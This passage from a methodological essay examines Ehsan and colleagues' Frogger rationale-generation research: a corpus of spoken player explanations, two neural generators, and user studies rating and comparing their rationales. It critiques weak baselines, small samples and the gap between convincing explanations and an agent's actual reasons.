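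In the robot study, "more satisfying" means that these viewers preferred how the rationale robot expressed itself to two alternatives that gave no reason in words. That may be most of what the designer of a game companion needs to know. A rescue worker also has to know when to rely on the robot, and the rankings provide no evidence that rationales help with that.

Ehsan and colleagues write that the robot's ability to explain itself boosted "satisfaction and confidence". The ranking question covered only satisfaction, so the evidence about confidence comes from the written comments. All three robots succeeded and failed in the same way, so any extra confidence in Robot A's ability would have come from its words, not better performance.

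The researchers recognised part of this problem. As future work, they proposed adding more and more errors to the rationales to find out how inaccurate they could become before people's confidence and rapport suffered.

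## 2018: a corpus of spoken reasons and two generators trained on it

Ehsan and colleagues' first generator learned its sentences from a hand-written grammar. For their next system, they built a tool to collect more spoken explanations from players, in the players' own words, and trained two generators on the resulting corpus. The two generators take different amounts of the board as input. The 2018 workshop paper and the 2019 paper describe the same tool, corpus and generators, but each includes a few details that the other lacks.

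### Replacing the grammar

The grammar was probably meant to be temporary. In the 2017 preprint, Ehsan and colleagues already mentioned that a corpus of human speech could replace it later. In the workshop paper, they call writing such a grammar "a costly endeavor in terms of authorial effort". Each new game would need a new grammar. The paper is about characters in video games, and earlier systems for talking characters had also needed a lot of hand-written material. A game studio would gain little from an automatic explainer if its writers first had to compose the explanations.

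The researchers also wanted to know whether the method worked on natural speech, which is less regular than sentences from a grammar.

When the researchers dropped the grammar, they lost the known right answers they had used to check the 2017 network. The later papers do not replace them with another automatic test.

### The collection tool

In 2017, players recorded a video of their game and uploaded it to an online transcription service. They then read the transcript, picked out the remarks they considered important and assigned each one to an action. The new tool did the transcription and the matching during the game. Ehsan and colleagues describe a session as having three parts.

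1. **Tutorial.** The player learned how to play, how to explain a move aloud and how to correct an explanation.
2. **Play.** After every move the game paused for 10 seconds and the microphone switched on by itself. The player explained the move, and speech recognition software turned the remark into text, which the player could edit. Players could also take more or less time than the default 10 seconds.
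3. **Review.** After the game, the player stepped through all the moves, watched a replay of each one and could edit its explanation again.

The researchers first tried the tool on 14 players, who often repeated a move for the same reason. A player hopping up through three empty rows would have to say three times that the way was clear. The researchers therefore added a "redo" button, which attached the previous explanation to the new move.

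The pause ties each remark to one move, so the researchers did not have to match remarks to moves afterwards. In an ordinary think-aloud session people talk while they decide, but here players explained a move they had already made, with time to look at the board. They could probably see whether the move had worked before explaining it. Explaining moves afterwards suits the aim of producing human-sounding reasons, but it makes the corpus a less direct record of how players choose their moves.

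### Two thousand remarks

The researchers ran the tool on TurkPrime, a service built on top of Amazon Mechanical Turk. Sixty people took part for about 36 minutes each and produced more than 2,000 pairs of a game state and an explanation, or about 33 pairs per person, compared with 19 in 2017. The papers do not report how many pairs came from the "redo" button, so the number of different explanations may be well below 2,000.

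Ehsan and colleagues did not clean the data themselves. They write in the workshop paper that it could go into the network "with zero manual cleaning" because the players had already had two chances to correct their text. This saved work, but any mistake a player overlooked became training data.

The grammar supplied a sentence for every possible move on a map, including foolish ones, whereas the corpus contains only positions that these 60 people reached and moves that they chose. The trained agent does not learn to play as people do. If it goes where few players went, the generator has few similar examples to draw on, and these may be the moves a spectator finds most puzzling.

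### Turning a board into symbols

This example turns a board into a string of symbols, followed by the frog's position, the last action and the lives left. The board is invented and has only four rows and five columns. G marks a goal square, C a car, F the frog and a dot an empty square.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | G | G | G | G |
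| 2 | . | . | . | . | . |
| 3 | . | . | C | . | . |
| 4 | . | C | . | F | . |

The frog has just moved right, from column 3 to column 4, and has three lives left. Reading the rows from top to bottom gives this input:

G G G G G . . . . . . . C . . . C . F . 4 4 right 3

The first 20 symbols are the squares, the two 4s are the frog's column and row, and the last two entries are the action and the lives. A player might explain the move by saying there had been a car in front and another on the left. To connect that explanation with this input, the network has to use the word "right", because the cars were next to the frog's previous square, not its present one.

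The new generators received one board per example instead of two. It is not entirely clear whether the real input showed the board before or after the move. The workshop paper refers to images of the game from when players gave their explanations, which suggests the board after the move.

The real input had 261 positions and, according to the workshop paper, could contain 491 different symbols, which is many for a game with five actions and a few kinds of object. Some may have encoded the frog's position, but neither paper lists the symbols.

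### A smaller kind of memory cell

The generators kept the encoder-decoder design with attention, but the researchers replaced the LSTM cells of 2017 with gated recurrent units (GRUs). In the 2019 paper, Ehsan and colleagues say they did so because they had little training data. A GRU updates its running summary h at each step t with a single equation:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

The new material is h̃, and z is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The cell keeps its old summary where z is close to 0 and replaces it with h̃ where z is close to 1. An LSTM cell uses two separate lists, one for how much to keep and one for how much to add. Both types of cell also have one more gate and a set of weights for computing the new material, so a GRU needs three sets of weights and an LSTM needs four.

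The researchers used a hidden size of 256, so h is a list of 256 numbers. If each input symbol also becomes a list of 256 numbers, a GRU layer has 3 × 256 × 512 = 393,216 weights, leaving out a few small terms. An LSTM layer of the same size has 524,288. Having fewer weights makes the network less able to memorise the corpus of about 2,000 examples, though even the GRU layer has far more weights than there are examples.

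The decoder had a vocabulary of 1,104 words. At each step, it assigned every word a probability based on the board and the words it had already generated. Training ran for 100 epochs, so the network went through each of the players' remarks 100 times.

The network in this phase had the same general design as the first phase's, but a different type of cell and a different hidden size. Ehsan and Riedl wrote in 2020 that the two phases used the same network.

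### Two views of the board

Ehsan and colleagues trained the network in two configurations to get two styles of rationale. The focused-view generator receives only the 7-by-7 window around the frog, which was enough for the Q-learning agent to play well. They argue that a good explanation of a move usually needs no more than this, and they expected the small window to lead to short rationales about the frog's immediate surroundings.

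The complete-view generator receives the whole board. The researchers expected its rationales to be longer and to cover objects farther away and moves further ahead. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that it could also mention things the agent had not considered. The 2019 paper leaves open whether a generator should use the same information as the agent or use more and face a harder learning problem.

Both papers describe the two configurations in terms of short-term and long-term planning. The rationales differ in how far ahead the speaker appears to look, but neither generator plans anything, and the agent makes the same moves whichever one is used.

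The fixed length of 261 symbols fits the complete-view input but is much longer than the focused-view input needs. The focused view is a 7-by-7 window of 49 squares, so with the position, action and lives, its input would need only 50-odd symbols. Either the figure describes only the complete-view input, or the researchers padded the focused-view input with dummy symbols.

The researchers also added noise to the complete-view generator's training boards by giving each square a 20% chance of having its symbol replaced with a dummy value. With a whole board and only 2,000 examples, the contents of some distant square will match what players said by chance. For example, if a log was in the top left corner most times players talked about waiting, the network might learn to write about waiting whenever a log is there. Often blanking that square makes the connection less useful, so the network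 has to draw on other parts of the board.

The noise can also remove the object a player was talking about. In the miniature board, each car has an 80% chance of remaining, so both remain with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In the other 36% of cases, at least one car is missing, but the sentence the network must learn still mentions both. The 2017 noise was coarser because it blanked out entire rows, including whole lanes of traffic.

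The two generators therefore differ in two ways:

| | No noise | Noise on 20% of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 7-by-7 window | focused-view generator | not reported |
| Whole board | not reported | complete-view generator |

The papers report both differences but do not separate their effects. Any extra length or vagueness in the complete-view generator's sentences could come from the larger view, or from training with missing objects, which may favour remarks that fit many boards. Training generators with the other two combinations would have shown which. In *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, a retrospective essay in The Gradient, Ehsan attributes the two styles to changes in the neural architecture, but the papers describe changes only in the input.

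Accounts of the first generator's input in 2017 conflict, which also makes it unclear which view was new in 2018. Ehsan and Riedl write that it already had a 7-by-7 window, in which case the complete view was the addition. According to the preprint, however, each state included "a full representation of the Frogger map". That would make the first generator closer to the complete-view one, since it combined the whole board with noise. The earlier texts are probably more reliable, because the researchers wrote them at the time and explained the noise in terms of rows of the map.

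### What the generators wrote

The 2019 paper prints four pairs of rationales for the same actions. For the move to the right, the focused-view generator mentioned the cars on the left and in front, while the complete-view generator wrote about being more centred on the board. These are excerpts from the other three pairs:

| Action | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Up | "The path in front of me was clear so it was safe" | "making sure that the truck won't hit me" |
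| Left | "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." | "I'm going to jump off if the law goes to the right" |
| Down | "I had to move back so that I do not fall off." | "make sure that the laws are aligned when I jump" |

The speech recognition software evidently confused "log" with "law", which sound alike in many American accents. The decoder can write only words from its vocabulary, which came from the players' remarks, so "law" must have been in the transcripts. When players left the mistake uncorrected, the network learned to use both words for floating objects on the river, and both appear in its rationale for the move down. The rationale for the move left also contains the phrase "the logs and top or not going to reach me", in which "and top or" is probably a mishearing of "at top are".

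All the obvious errors are in the complete-view rationales, which are also longer, averaging about 28 words against 16 for the focused-view ones. Nearly all of that difference comes from the river, where the complete-view rationales have 37 and 34 words and the focused-view ones 13 and 12. For the move right, both generators wrote 22 words, and for the move up they wrote 17 and 18. Four pairs are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers do not say how they selected them, but "concise" and "detailed" may describe the two generators better on the river than on the road.

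A longer rationale is not necessarily more informative. The complete-view rationale for the move up is circular because the speaker moves forward, while avoiding the truck, in order to move forward one spot. The focused-view rationale gives a simple reason that a spectator could check by looking at the screen.

### No accuracy score

Neither the workshop paper nor the 2019 paper reports an automatic accuracy score for these generators on examples kept out of training. The 2017 generator matched the right grammar rule in 69% to 80% of cases on its own maps, but that figure does not apply to the new networks, which have different cells, inputs and training sentences. In his essay for The Gradient, Ehsan writes that the team already knew it could generate accurate rationales and now wanted to find out whether people found them plausible. The evidence for accuracy came from the 2017 generator,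 while for the two new ones the researchers relied on people who rated and compared their sentences.

Counting exact matches would have been too strict, but other automatic measures do not require a match. One is perplexity, which measures how well a network predicts the words of remarks it has not trained on. For a remark of m words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/m) · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X) )

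Here X is the game input and yᵢ is the i-th word. A network that assigned equal probability to all 1,104 words would have a perplexity of 1,104, and one that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Comparing the two generators' perplexities on the same held-out remarks would have shown whether the whole board helped to predict what players said.

Perplexity does not measure whether a rationale describes the board accurately. The researchers could have tested this by checking the objects each rationale mentions against the game state. If a rationale mentions a truck in front of the frog, for example, the symbols for the nearby squares show whether there is one. This check would catch rationales that describe things that aren't there, but it would not establish that the truck was the agent's reason for moving.

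The papers also do not establish how much of the output was new. A network with several hundred thousand weights, trained for 100 passes over 2,000 remarks, may memorize some of them. The rationale about jumping when the "laws" are aligned could be a new combination of phrases or a complete copy of one player's remark. Comparing each output with the closest sentence in the corpus would have helped to settle this. If most outputs were copies, the generator would largely be retrieving old remarks, and its fluency would reflect the players' English more than its own ability to compose sentences.

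The papers also report no tests of the generators on unfamiliar maps, where the 2017 version did much worse. A window that moves with the frog might reduce that problem, but no result in the papers confirms this.

### Which other games the method could handle

The workshop paper describes the collection tool as independent of the game and says that adapting it to other turn-based environments would take little extra work, but the researchers had used it only with Frogger. In both papers they restrict it to games with discrete actions, which have natural breaks where the tool can ask for an explanation. A driving game has no such breaks, so stopping it every few seconds would disturb the player, while letting it run would make it harder to match remarks to actions. The search and rescue robot from the researchers' earlier paper raises the same difficulty, since its operator cannot pause a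 rescue in a collapsing building to explain an action.

Ehsan and colleagues also point out that the system is not interactive. It produces a sentence for each move, but a user who finds the sentence unconvincing cannot challenge it or ask for another explanation. They suggest letting users do both in later versions.

The researchers do not know how much data a larger game would require. If each square of a 7-by-7 window could hold just three kinds of object, the window would have 3⁴⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2 × 10²³. Most would never occur in play, and the network does not need an example of each, because similar boards often call for similar reasons, though how far that similarity extends depends on the game. At the pace of the Frogger sessions, players would need about 360 hours to produce 20,000 pairs, and the researchers do not estimate whether a more complicated game would need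 that many or far more.

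## 2019: 128 people rate the rationales

Because the two new generators learned from free speech, Ehsan and colleagues had no list of right answers to mark them against, so they asked people to judge the rationales. 128 participants watched a frog make five moves, read three rationales for each move and rated them all. The researchers wanted to check that people preferred the generated rationales to remarks drawn at random from the corpus, and to learn what makes a rationale convincing. They reported the study briefly in the 2018 workshop paper and at greater length in 2019.

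### One move, three rationales

The researchers recruited the participants through TurkPrime, the service they had used to collect the corpus. Participants were between 23 and 68 years old, 46% were women, and all came from the United States (93%) or India. The researchers split them into two groups of 64, one to judge rationales from the focused-view generator and the other to judge those from the complete-view generator. The procedure was otherwise the same.

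Each video showed a single move with three rationales beside it, identified only by letters:

- The candidate rationale was the generator's output for that move.
- The exemplary rationale was the best human remark for the move. Three researchers each chose one from the corpus, then compared their choices until they agreed.
- The random rationale was a remark drawn from the corpus by chance.

The frog went up in two videos and down, left and right in the other three. The moves covered the road, the river and the crossing point between them. The researchers used only five videos because people in a pretest tired noticeably beyond that number. Participants gave each rationale four ratings, which made 12 per video and 60 in all, and had to explain their ratings in writing. The average session lasted 49 minutes.

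### Human moves in the videos

Human players, not the Q-learning agent, moved the frog in the videos. Ehsan and colleagues state in the 2019 paper that they took the moves from these players and fed them to the generators. Other accounts attribute the moves to the agent. In the workshop paper, Ehsan and colleagues describe each move as "an action taken by an agent playing Frogger". Georgia Tech told readers that spectators had watched the AI play, and Ehsan and Riedl also wrote that the agent was taking the actions. The 2019 statement is the most specific of these and probably the most reliable.

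Using human moves was practical because the researchers needed a good human remark for every move, and the corpus contained remarks only about moves that people had made. But it also made the generators' task easier, since the study did not test them on a trained agent's unusual moves, for which the corpus had few examples.

The five positions may even have been part of the training data. The exemplary rationales came from the corpus and had to fit the moves shown, so the moves could have come from the same recordings. Neither paper says whether the researchers kept these positions out of training. If the positions were included, the network was trained on the matching human remarks 100 times before it generated its own.

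Using human moves also limits what the ratings can show about explaining an AI system. The study tested whether a network could write a convincing reason for a person's move. No learned policy produced the five moves, so participants could not have learned anything about such a policy, even from rationales they rated highly.

### Four statements

Participants marked their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each statement stood for what the researchers call a dimension of perception.

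| Dimension | Statement | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "This rationale makes me confident in the character's ability to perform its task." | expected performance, in models of technology and robot acceptance |
| Human-likeness | "This rationale looks like it was made by a human." | research on how people treat robots as social beings |
| Adequate justification | "This rationale adequately justifies the action taken." | quality of output, in a technology acceptance model |
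| Understandability | "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did." | perceived ease of use, in the same model |

Technology acceptance models try to predict whether people will adopt a new tool. The oldest one the researchers used, the Technology Acceptance Model, relies on how useful and how easy to use people expect the tool to be. A later one, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, includes the performance people expect from the tool. These models were designed for ordinary software, which does not act on its own or talk like a person, so Ehsan and colleagues could not simply copy their questions. They narrowed down a list of dimensions through pretests, informal interviews with experts and participants, and reading on robot acceptance. Ehsan and Riedl say the findings of the three-robot study also contributed.

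The statements come from a model of acceptance, which affects how to read the answers. Such a model deals with users' impressions because these influence whether they adopt a product. "Understandability" in this study comes from perceived ease of use, and a product can seem easy to use even to someone who misunderstands how it works.

### Better than a random remark

The researchers analysed the ratings with a multi-level model, a form of regression for data in which the same person gives many answers. In a simplified form, which leaves out how the factors combine, it is

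rating = average + effect of rationale type + effect of dimension + effect of group + uₚ + error

Here uₚ is participant p's general tendency to give high or low marks. Without this term, marks from a few generous participants could look like many independent favourable opinions.

Both generators scored higher than the random remarks on all four dimensions (b = 1.90, t(252) = 8.09, p < 0.001). If b, the estimated difference, is in points on the rating scale, the generated rationales scored almost two points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.4. The text gives this one coefficient for both generators and all four dimensions, and the separate averages appear only in a chart.

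A lead of two points out of a possible four is large, but the baseline is weak because a random remark may describe a different part of the board or name a different direction from the one in the video. The researchers also call the baseline low and say that beating it shows the generated rationales are "not nonsensical".

A stronger baseline would have revealed more. Suppose the frog hops up into an empty lane. The sentences in this table are invented:

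| Baseline | Possible sentence | What a generator would show by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Any remark (used in the study) | "I jumped left to catch the log." | Its sentence has some connection with the move. |
| Any remark about the same action | "I went up to get onto the log." | It also takes the board into account. |
| The remark from the most similar board | "I went up because no cars were coming." | It adds something to looking up old remarks. |

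The third baseline would have been especially useful here because the generators may have memorised parts of their small corpus. If a lookup program had done equally well, the neural network would have been unnecessary, at least for moves like these five.

People agreed more strongly that the generator's sentences looked human than that the random remarks did, even though the generator's sentences were the only machine-made text on the screen. The random remarks were human speech, taken from the same corpus as the exemplary ones. People seem to have been judging whether a person would say this about this move, which is a reasonable way to read the statement. The human-likeness ratings therefore mainly reflect how well a sentence suited its situation and are poor evidence that people could not tell machine writing from human writing.

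### The distance from the best human remarks

The exemplary rationales scored significantly higher than the candidates in both groups. Communications of the ACM noted that people favoured the human versions even though nobody had told them which ones a machine had written.

The gap in ratings between the exemplary and generated rationales was smaller for the complete-view generator than for the focused-view generator (p = 0.005). This was partly because the complete-view rationales received higher ratings, and partly because people rated the exemplary rationales lower when they appeared beside complete-view ones. The second result surprised the researchers. The two conditions differed only in the candidate rationales, so the exemplary ones should have been the same in both groups. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that people were probably rating the three rationales relative to one another.

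The human rationale's rating can therefore change with the rationales shown beside it. A generator can come closer to that rating by producing better rationales or by making the human one look worse. The random remark may have made a mediocre candidate look good. A user of a real system would normally see one rationale at a time, and the study cannot show how highly people would rate it without the other two for comparison.

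The statistic for the drop in the exemplary ratings, t(1530) = −32.12, is hard to believe. If the test pooled the ratings as its degrees of freedom suggest, the same human sentences lost about 2.8 standard deviations because they were shown beside a different rationale. A drop that large would have narrowed the gap far more than p = 0.005 implies. The figure may belong to another comparison, such as exemplary against random. A smaller error is that the reported effect of dimension has two degrees of freedom, when four dimensions should give three. Neither problem casts doubt on the order of the three types of rationale, but the size of the drop remains unknown.

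The researchers became more cautious in describing the gap. In the workshop paper, Ehsan and colleagues conclude that their rationales were "close to matching the upper bound of human rationales", although they also report that the exemplary rationales did significantly better. The 2019 paper omits this phrase. Its introduction calls the rationales "plausible and high-quality", and its summary of the study claims only that they are plausible compared with the baselines. Ehsan calls them "viable" in his later essay for The Gradient.

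Georgia Tech still made the stronger claim in its April 2019 announcement, which called the AI's explanations "a close second" to the human ones. The only other competitor was a random remark, so second place means little, and the text of the papers does not give the averages needed to judge whether it was close. The announcement also says that spectators ranked the rationales, but the papers describe separate ratings.

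The comparison may also have been too hard on the generators, because the exemplary rationales were the best that three researchers could find in a corpus of more than 2,000 remarks. An ordinary player's explanation of the same move would probably have scored lower. The generators scored between human remarks about the wrong moment and excellent ones about the right moment. The study did not include typical human remarks about the right moment, which the generators had learned to imitate.

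### Five sentences from each generator

Each group saw five sentences from its generator, so the evaluation of the two systems covers only ten generated sentences. Most of the 7,680 ratings are repeated judgements of the same few texts.

The published statistics suggest that the researchers averaged each person's ratings across the five moves before running the tests. With 128 people, three types of rationale and four dimensions, there are 128 × 3 × 4 = 1,536 combinations. Subtracting one for each of the six averages (three types in two groups) leaves 1,530, the number of degrees of freedom in two of the reported tests. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it agrees with the 2019 paper's limitations, where the researchers say they averaged the ratings and gave every mistake equal weight.

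Averaging in this way shows whether other people would rate these five sentences similarly, but not whether another five sentences from the same generator would do as well. Suppose a generator writes good rationales for 60% of moves, which people rate 4, and poor ones for the rest, which they rate 2. Its long-run average is 3.2. But in about a third of random samples of five moves, at least four rationales would be good, and the average would be 3.6 or higher. Recruiting another thousand participants to rate such a sample would measure its average more precisely but would not move it closer to 3.2.

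With only five moves, a test that counts moves instead of people cannot reach significance, even if one side wins every comparison. If a generator were no better than the random remarks, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that one side would win all five. That probability, 0.0625, is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The generators beat the random remarks by so much that they are unlikely to have been producing mostly nonsense. The differences between the two generators are less certain. The complete-view rationales scored higher overall (t(1530) = 8.33), but a single focused-view sentence that happened to be poor could account for a good part of that gap. The test also seems, from its degrees of freedom, to have counted several ratings from the same person as independent. In the workshop paper, Ehsan and colleagues warn that a comparison between the two groups is only suggestive. They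 later asked new participants to compare the two styles directly.

Five moves are also too few to show how a move's importance affects ratings, and the average gives every move equal weight. Ehsan and colleagues note that a mistake at a critical step may damage confidence more than the same mistake at a harmless one. For example, a rationale that overlooks a truck about to hit the frog would alarm most viewers more than one that overlooks a truck two lanes away.

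### What people looked for

The researchers collected written comments to explain the ratings. They coded these much as they had coded the comments on the three robots, and settled on five qualities, which they call components, that influenced the ratings.

| Component | Meaning | Dimensions it influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | describes the relevant events correctly | confidence, adequate justification, understandability |
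| Intelligibility | is coherent and mostly free of errors | confidence, human-likeness |
| Awareness | shows a grasp of how the game works | confidence, adequate justification |
| Relatability | gives the reason in a way the reader can identify with | human-likeness, understandability |
| Strategic detail | shows foresight and planning | confidence, human-likeness |

Contextual accuracy influenced three of the four dimensions. One participant reported very low confidence after reading random and focused-view rationales that mentioned an object not in the scene or got the order of events wrong. The focused-view generator therefore made at least one mistake that a viewer could spot, but the researchers do not count how many. Accuracy alone was not enough, since another participant marked down rationales for "just stating the obvious".

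To have confidence in the frog, people also wanted signs that it was aware of danger and thinking ahead. One complained of rationales that seemed "short-sighted and unable to think ahead". Garbled rationales lowered confidence, but clear ones usually didn't raise it unless they also showed awareness or planning. This may be why Ehsan and Riedl's 2020 list of the components of confidence leaves out intelligibility.

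As with the three robots, any difference in confidence came from the words, since all three rationales in a video accompanied the same hop. One participant wrote that two of the rationales made them "believe in the character's ability to judge their surroundings". A separate network wrote one of these rationales after a person had already made the move, though the reaction is natural for a sentence about nearby cars. The ratings show that wording can change how capable a character appears, but not that it helps people recognise a capable one.

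People disagreed most about what makes a text seem human. Some took spelling errors as a sign of a human author, because people make mistakes. Others expected a computer to get things wrong. One wrote that a computer "just does not have the knowledge to understand what is going on", and took an error-free rationale as a sign of a human author. The generators' speech-recognition errors, such as "law" for "log", could therefore have raised their human-likeness scores with some readers and lowered them with others.

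People were similarly divided over planning. Some considered foresight a human quality, while others associated logical planning with the rigid thinking of a computer. An average can hide such a split. If half the readers add a point for an error and the other half subtract one, the average stays the same, and a designer who looks only at the average would conclude that errors make no difference.

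Participants disagreed less about relatability. Rationales seemed more human when they matched what the reader had been thinking or expressed emotions such as hope and doubt. A designer could add such emotions to almost any sentence, whatever system had chosen the move.

The links between components and dimensions are the researchers' interpretation of the comments, and the researchers do not report how many people mentioned each component. They also do not report scoring every rationale for, say, contextual accuracy and checking whether the more accurate ones received higher confidence ratings. The Gradient essay nevertheless presents the map of these links as more important than the finding that the rationales were viable. The map is useful as a list of things to investigate, since it suggests specific features to vary one at a time.

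Some of the quotations also differ between the two papers. In the workshop version, participant 11 says that the random and exemplary rationales both had nothing to do with the situation, and that the complete-view one was clearly the best. In the 2019 version of the comment, the participant dismisses only the random rationale and no longer criticizes the exemplary one, which was the human benchmark. Participant 41 prefers a focused-view rationale to the exemplary one in both papers. In the workshop version, the participant objects that a car in front did not by itself force the frog to move, but in the 2019 version the participant makes a general point about context.

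Participant 11 also comments on both generators, although each group saw only one. The numbering may have restarted in the second group, or the researchers may have made an error when they replaced the letters participants had used with the names of the rationales. These discrepancies do not affect the ratings, but they make the quotations less reliable evidence of what a particular person thought about a particular rationale.

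### A feeling of understanding

A person who agrees that a rationale "helped me understand" is reporting a feeling, and this study, like the one with the robots, included no task to test whether the person did understand. Most viewers could probably think of a reason for a simple hop into an empty lane before they read one. They could then give a high rating to a rationale that matched their own idea, even if they learned nothing from it.

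The comments suggest that this happened. According to Ehsan and colleagues, participants put themselves in the agent's place, and one asked, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" Participants rated more relatable rationales as more understandable. Asking whether they would give the same reasons is a sensible test when the player is human, as it was here, but it works less well for a learned policy. Suppose an agent has learned to hop left whenever the top right corner of its window is empty. An accurate description of that habit would let viewers predict exactly when it would next hop left, but few of them would have given that reason themselves, and they might well rate it below a sentence about avoiding a car.

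## 2019: 65 people choose between short and detailed rationales

Each participant in the rating study had read rationales from only one of the generators, so the study could not establish which one people preferred. For the second study in their 2019 paper, Ehsan and colleagues showed new participants both styles together and asked them to choose. About three-quarters preferred the complete-view generator, which took the whole board as input and produced more detailed rationales. The rest preferred the focused-view generator, whose input was a small window around the frog.

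### Four questions

The 65 participants were between 23 and 59 years old, 57% were women, and nearly all lived in the United States. None had taken part in the rating study. They watched the same five moves with the same generated sentences, but this time without any human remarks for comparison. Georgia Tech reported that they did not know the sentences fell into two categories of style. The task took about 46 minutes on average. After the videos, participants answered four questions about "System A" and "System B" and gave their reasons:

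- What is the most important difference between the two styles?
- Which style makes you more confident in the agent's ability to do its task?
- If you had a companion robot that had just made a mistake, which style would you want it to use?
- Which would you want if the robot had done something that was not wrong, but that you had not expected?

The last two questions were hypothetical. Participants had read explanations of five hops in Frogger and had to imagine what they would want from a companion robot in a different situation. The paper does not mention a mistake or a surprising move in any of the videos. The answers are evidence of what people expect to find useful, which may differ from what would help them when a real robot fails.

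### The counts

| Question | Complete view | Focused view |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 48 (76%) | 15 (24%) |
| After a mistake | 46 (73%) | 17 (27%) |
| After an unexpected action | 45 (71%) | 18 (29%) |

Each row adds up to 63, and the paper does not account for the other two participants. They could not have changed the outcome, because even if both had always chosen the focused view, the closest result would have been 45 to 20. The researchers report that all three preferences were significant (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p < 0.001), although their sentence about the third result repeats the wording of the second, presumably by mistake.

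Georgia Tech announced that people preferred the detailed style by a "3-to-1 margin" when an AI makes a mistake or behaves unexpectedly, but the ratios for those two questions were 2.7 to 1 and 2.5 to 1. Only the confidence question, which that part of the announcement does not mention, had a ratio above 3 to 1.

Participants made one overall choice per question, after all five moves. As with the ratings, one very good or very bad sentence could therefore have swayed many people. Asking for a choice after each move would also have shown whether people preferred the complete view on the road as well as on the river, where its published examples were almost three times as long as the focused view's.

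### Detail as a sign of planning

Every participant named the level of detail and clarity as the main difference. Many also inferred how the agents thought. They described the focused-view agent as acting "in the spur of the moment" and the complete-view agent as thinking ahead about broader strategy. One participant wrote that the focused-view agent "thinks more simply and is prone to mistakes". Both agents made the same hops, so neither could have been more prone to mistakes. The detailed rationales mentioned later moves, and people took this as evidence that the agent had planned them.

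When people imagined a robot that had made a mistake, they wanted a mental model of it, an idea of how it works that would help them predict and correct it. One wanted to know the steps behind the mistake to "fix a problem within that reasoning". When they imagined an unexpected action, they were less interested in correcting the robot and more interested in seeing the situation from its point of view. Most of them cared little about grammatical errors, and one wrote that the details made up for the text being harder to read.

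Some people who preferred the focused view thought short sentences would make a fault easier to find, because they could check one step at a time. This is reasonable, since a long account of several moves can make it hard to spot the one that went wrong. Others liked rationales that anyone could understand, whatever their education. But people on both sides assumed that the sentences would describe the reasoning behind the mistake. If the sentences did not, the participant who hoped to fix the robot's reasoning could correct something that had played no part in its decision.

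According to the paper's abstract, participants preferred detailed rationales "to form a stable mental model of the agent's behavior". This describes what people wanted, but the researchers did not check what models people had formed or whether those models were correct.

An earlier experiment shows how they could have done so. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 17 people music recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (how truthfully each part describes the system) and completeness (how much of the system the explanation covers). They repeatedly asked participants why the system had chosen a song, then scored their understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones. People whose explanations were high in both qualities got three of the four best scores. Completeness helped more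 than soundness, but people lost trust in the explanations when soundness was very low.

This small music study seems to support the Frogger participants who wanted more detail. However, its more complete explanations described more of the recommender itself, while a complete-view rationale can describe more of the Frogger board without adding information about the agent.

### The authors' conclusions and advice

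Participants did not know how the two styles were designed, but they described them much as Ehsan and colleagues had intended. One wrote that the complete-view rationale took "the entire picture" into account and that the main difference between the styles was the "scope of events". The researchers call these answers the first validation that the generators' output reflected the intended design.

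The answers are good evidence that people could perceive the difference, but weaker evidence that the size of the view caused it, because only the complete-view generator was trained with noise. Participants were asked about explanations of an agent, but the one who noticed the scope of events was right only about the generators. The agent's view of the board would have been the same whichever generator described its moves.

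The researchers conclude that the best style depends on the context. Short rationales are easier to understand, but they leave out strategic detail, which can reduce people's confidence in the agent. A companion robot could have both generators and use the focused view when a short, simple rationale is enough. It would switch to the complete view, or a hybrid, to explain a failure or an unexpected action. The researchers add that a failure report from a search and rescue mission needs different details from one about a creative task such as making music.

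In the 2018 workshop paper, Ehsan and colleagues recommended a design like the focused view for rationales that describe the situation accurately, and the complete view when detail is important. A person investigating a failure needs accuracy at least as much as detail, so this advice could favour the focused view for that task, whereas the 2019 paper recommends the complete view. The 2019 paper does not discuss this conflict.

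### What the agent had to go on

A more serious problem is that the preferred style does not match the information the agent used. The Q-learning agent played with a 7-by-7 window of the board. If two boards differ only outside that window, the agent uses the same row of its Q-table and makes the same move. An object outside the window therefore cannot be the reason it chose that move over another.

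The complete-view generator receives all of s, so it can write different rationales for those two boards. In an invented example, the frog is in column 8 and a truck is approaching in column 12 of the same row, outside the window, which covers columns 5 to 11. The frog moves left, and the generator writes, "I moved left because a truck was coming from the right." This rationale describes the board correctly and sounds sensible, but the agent would have moved left even without the truck.

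One of the published complete-view rationales, in which the speaker moves right to be "more centered", may have a similar problem. The frog is always at the centre of its own window, so the window shows where the frog is on the board only when an edge is within three squares. The agent could have accounted for this position if its state also included the frog's coordinates, but the papers do not specify whether it did.

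Ehsan and Riedl wrote in 2020 that the focused view "accurately reflects what the agent is considering", while they had expected the complete view to draw on state information that the algorithm was not considering. The first statement somewhat overstates the match, because the focused-view generator received the same squares as the agent but none of its Q-values. Still, it could not cite a truck five columns away. The complete-view generator could, and in the preference study 48 of 63 people had more confidence in the agent whose explanations it produced.

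The people who chose the complete view may have been right about the five moves in the videos. Human players had made those moves while seeing the whole board, so the complete-view generator's input was closer to what they had seen. The mismatch arises when designers use the same generator to explain the Q-learning agent, or any robot whose sensors cover less than the generator's input. The 2019 paper left open whether a generator should have more information than the agent, and the preference study shows only which rationales people like to read.

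### Future reward in the Q-values

One argument for the complete view is that the agent's Q-values include expected future rewards. In the invented example from the first section, moving right scored 79.1 because two further hops would take the frog to the goal. A rationale that mentions later moves might therefore be closer to the basis of the agent's choice than one about the next square alone.

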